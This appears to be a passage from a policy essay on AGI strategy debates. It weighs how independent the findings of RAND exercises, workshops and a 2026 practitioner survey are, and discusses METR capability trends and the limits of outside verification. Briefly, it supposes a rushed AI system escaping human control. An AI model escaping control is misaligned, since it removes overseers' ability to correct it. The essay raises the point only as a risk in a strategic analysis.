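In reply to this kind of doubt, RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, need to be ready to adapt their plans to events that could happen this decade. RAND also promises, on the page for its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, to move past disagreements over definitions and consider real-world implications.

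These are good replies to someone who wants to ignore the subject, but they are less convincing as a way to avoid the concept, because planners still have to decide which implications to prepare for. Some preparations would also feed the security dilemma that Kreps describes. Huge data centers built in case AGI proves decisive may look to a rival like racing, although a crisis plan is unlikely to alarm a rival.

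### RAND's search for common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) say that these debates have become polarized, and they want to turn them toward designing concrete strategies. They argue that to realize the benefits of AI, humanity needs both an ecosystem in which people and AI coexist and people keep real power over their own future, and a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem.

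Human agency and lasting agreements between governments depend on each other. Governments that expect an attack will hand decisions to machines if they think it will let them act faster, even if that reduces human agency. An agreement between governments won't last if they lose control of the systems it covers.

The report has attracted interest in China. A commentary from Fudan University presents it as a new approach to global governance at a time of impasse, and describes its main theme as keeping humanity's options open. This suggests Chinese scholars can discuss the framework without first accepting American leadership in AI, though it isn't evidence of what the Chinese government would agree to.

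Both camps could probably accept the two prerequisites, a stable security architecture and meaningful agency, but largely because each could interpret them to fit its own policy. Someone who wants to race might take a stable security architecture to mean an American lead so large that nobody dares to challenge it, and might argue that people living under Chinese AI would have no meaningful agency. Someone who wants restraint might take it to mean inspections and limits on training, and might argue that nobody would keep any agency if a rushed system escaped control.

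The prerequisites do rule out some positions. A government that cared only about winning, and would let machines make its most important decisions to win, would fail the first, and one that stopped its own AI development without considering how its rivals would respond might fail the second. The prerequisites don't settle how fast a government between those extremes should develop AI. A president who accepted both would still have to decide whether to give the company in Two Moonshots the support it asked for.

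Frelinger and Mueller's plan to ride out the transition is easier for both camps to support in practice, because its measures would help however fast the transition happens.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Evidence could show whether testers get less time when competition increases, whether inspectors can detect a hidden training run, or how quickly a second country catches up. Experts may lack that evidence today, but they agree on roughly what it would look like. Whether AGI will arrive without warning is also a factual question, though experts might not know the answer for certain until AGI arrives.

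Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Two officials could both believe that racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 2 points. If one thinks the catastrophe would be three times as bad as domination, racing prevents 10 units of expected harm and adds 6. If the other thinks it would be ten times as bad, racing prevents 10 and adds 20. They would give opposite advice, and no test of a model could settle which official is right.

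The RAND model does not show this difference, because its shared cost combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. A 4 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing 100 both come to 40. Better evidence could change either probability, but the size of the loss is partly a judgment about what matters.

The survey, too, reports views on speed and safety without separating disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is from disagreement about how much risk to accept. Someone who leans toward speed may think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or may think it fairly likely and accept the risk. The researchers could compare each person's preference with their estimate of the risk and the highest risk they would accept. If the two camps gave similar probabilities but different limits, better forecasts would do little to reduce their disagreement.

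Shanahan and Reiner compare the choice to one the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead. More careful calculation could improve the estimate but not determine how low the odds had to be to justify going ahead.

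## How much the repeated findings prove

Of the eight groups compared earlier, five agreed that governments can't check claims about AI for themselves. Several of those five shared funders, experts or reading material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view independently.

### Who had ties to whom

The Future of Life Institute paid for the Capitol roundtable and helped organize it, and it also supported the 2026 survey. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, spoke at the survey's launch.

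RAND has more ties than any other organization. It commissioned the University of Pennsylvania papers jointly with Perry World House, and RAND experts attended the Capitol roundtable. According to Mauro, Mitre gave the keynote when the Institute for Security and Technology presented the survey. People had already answered the survey by then, so the keynote shows only that the organizers know each other. The background paper on RAND's five hard problems matters more, because the Capitol participants received it before they met and it could have influenced their discussion.

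Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based their survey questions partly on findings from earlier tabletop exercises, crisis simulations and conferences, which they don't name. A worry raised in an exercise could therefore have become one of the survey's answer options. The results show how many respondents share such a worry, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

Some of the funding overlaps too. Founders Pledge funded the project behind the CNAS workshop, and Kreps and colleagues list it among the donors for RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology both say their supporters don't determine their conclusions.

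Linked evidence is easy to count twice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that different communities seem to be converging on the need for red lines, and one of their examples is the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute published that statement and also supported their survey. The statement is still evidence, because its signers came from across the political spectrum, but it isn't as separate from the survey as "different communities" suggests.

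They also infer that several groups had noticed the same leap in capability, because their respondents' dates for AGI matched those of professional forecasters. But many of the respondents had probably read the forecasts, since nearly all had dealt with AI policy.

### What ten linked readouts are worth

A standard formula shows how much difference such ties can make. Suppose *n* readouts each estimate the same thing, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two results is *r*, meaning how strongly they tend to miss in the same direction. Together they carry as much information as

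*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent readouts. The formula comes from comparing averages. If one readout's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated readouts has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent ones has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

| Correlation (*r*) | Ten readouts are worth | The most that any number could be worth |
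|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one readout affirming a claim should double a reader's odds that the claim is true, ten independent readouts would raise the probability from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. Ten readouts that together provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones would raise it to about 78 percent.

Nobody knows what *r* is for these meetings. It can't be estimated from agreement alone, because the readouts would also agree if they were all correct. Its value also varies, since six runs of one RAND script must be more alike than a 2023 workshop and a 2026 survey.

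Of the five groups that affirmed the claim about checking, four have some tie to RAND: Two Moonshots, the Capitol roundtable, the Perry World House conference and the survey. If *r* is 0.5 among those four, together they count as 1.6 independent readouts, and a fifth with the same ties would bring the total to only 1.7. The actual fifth, the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, took place earlier and had different organizers. If its errors are independent of the others', it brings the total to 2.6.

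The same problem arises inside the survey, because respondents suggested other people to invite. In the foreword, Shanahan and Reiner say the sample size was designed to ensure that the group "was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for recruiting people who think alike. Even a correlation of 0.02 between any two respondents' answers would make the 111 respondents only as informative as about 35 independent ones.

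### What mixed rooms hide

Organizers brought defense practitioners and AI researchers together partly because the two groups know different things. Agreement between them would be especially valuable because each group could catch the other's mistakes. But readers can confirm that the groups agreed only if the organizers report each group's views separately.

The Federation of American Scientists doesn't do this for the Capitol roundtable, although its participants came from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. The Livermore summary doesn't do so either.

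An organizer can fairly write "most participants agreed" even when most of one group disagreed. Suppose a workshop has 40 defense practitioners and 40 AI researchers, and 50 of the 80 agree with a statement. Those 50 could be 25 from each group, or 36 practitioners and 14 researchers.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closest, remarking that views on AI's opportunities split "along respondents' professional backgrounds". But the remark concerns one open question, and they give no figures and don't say which professions took which side.

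They could probably produce such figures, since they asked respondents about their expertise. But the groups would be small, with about 61 people naming technology or technology policy as a main area and about 39 naming defense. Even if nobody had named both, a gap of less than 20 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance. The technology category also combines people who build AI with people who write policy about it, so it wouldn't isolate the researchers.

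The signed Pennsylvania papers avoid this problem, but only Brundage had worked at an AI company. The other five authors study politics, war or arms control. Brundage's forecast for AGI was the earliest in the volume, which fits the idea that people from AI companies expect faster progress, but one person's forecast is too little evidence to confirm it.

A comment at the survey's launch suggests that separate results might look quite different. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said she saw more agreement about AI and biological weapons among the respondents than among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Her comparison was informal, and she was the panelist who misread the survey's figure for that risk. She may still be right, in which case a finding that looks settled among security practitioners is disputed among the people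 who know the laboratory work best.

### Findings that have aged

Participants could judge only the AI they knew about or expected, and AI has since improved faster than many of them assumed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

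The background paper for the Capitol roundtable had used a long-run average doubling time of seven months. That figure was already out of date, because a month earlier ryan_greenblatt (2025) had estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for 2025 was around 135 days, or four and a half months.

The table compares three groups with METR's measurements from about the same time. The September 2025 figure is for GPT-5, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the online forum LessWrong. The early 2026 figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

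| Group | When it gave its views | Time horizon at about that time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa workshop | March 2025 | About 1 hour | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Capitol roundtable | September 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| 2026 survey | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | About 12 hours, in March | Cotra |
| None (for comparison) | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks | Kinniment and colleagues |

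At the seven-month pace, the time horizon would have reached about nine hours by November 2026. The exact lengths are less certain than the pace. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR has since changed its tasks, so the rows don't form a single series. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while plausible errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

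#### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Also in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that research progress at the company was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

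Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a company in 2027 will probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change, so the two publications are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

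However, models did worse on the parts of METR's newer tests that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Military planning is also messy and hard to score, so METR's trend may be a better guide to cyber operations than to running a campaign.

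#### Which conclusions depend on the older pace

Forecasts and judgments about particular models are the findings most likely to be out of date. Livermore's panelists thought it too early to identify immediate national security uses for language models, but they were judging the models of January 2024. In 2026, public models reached the coding ability that one of the Ottawa scenarios expects in 2030.

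The survey's median date of 2032 for AGI is also in doubt. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cited two forecasts in support of it. One was from the AI Futures Project's model, and the project has since moved to much earlier dates. The practitioners surveyed might also give earlier dates now, since several said in the survey that their forecasts had shortened in recent months.

Slow adoption is a finding about institutions, so faster AI progress doesn't refute it, but it does make slow adoption a bigger disadvantage. If a military needs three years to bring a model into use, the best models' time horizon would grow about 35-fold in that time at a doubling time of seven months, or about 1,000-fold at 3.6 months. A military that could switch to a newer model late in the process would lose much less than one that had to field the model it started with.

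Faster progress also gives the leader a larger advantage before rivals catch up, even if they take just as long. A seven-month lag was one doubling at the older pace and is nearly two at the newer one. Theft could still erase that advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for an AI that can replace human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

Some arguments against a decisive lead don't depend on the pace. One example is that no one can predict an enemy's random choice.

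The finding about checking claims looks stronger than before, because the practitioners' complaint now has support from outside their own meetings. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't examine much of the evidence behind them.

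### Why repetition still counts

Under the formula, extra readouts never reduce the total as long as *r* is between 0 and 1. Some evidence also suggests that *r* is well below 1, even among groups with close ties. The papers that RAND and Perry World House jointly commissioned reach different conclusions about speed, and in one of them Fearon rejects two of the dangers on his editors' list.

Different formats also have different weaknesses. The script of a RAND exercise can push players toward a conclusion, but people answering a questionnaire alone don't see it. Ready-made answers can distort a survey but not an open discussion. When players, panelists and survey respondents all say that governments depend too heavily on what companies tell them, no single format's weakness can explain the agreement. If they share an error, it most likely comes from who took part, since organizers in all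 these formats mostly invited people who already worked on AI policy.

Results that don't suit the sponsor deserve extra weight. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but most respondents to a survey it supported put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. OpenAI publishes system cards for its models, but a workshop it helped run in 2023 concluded that outsiders usually can't check the claims in such documents.
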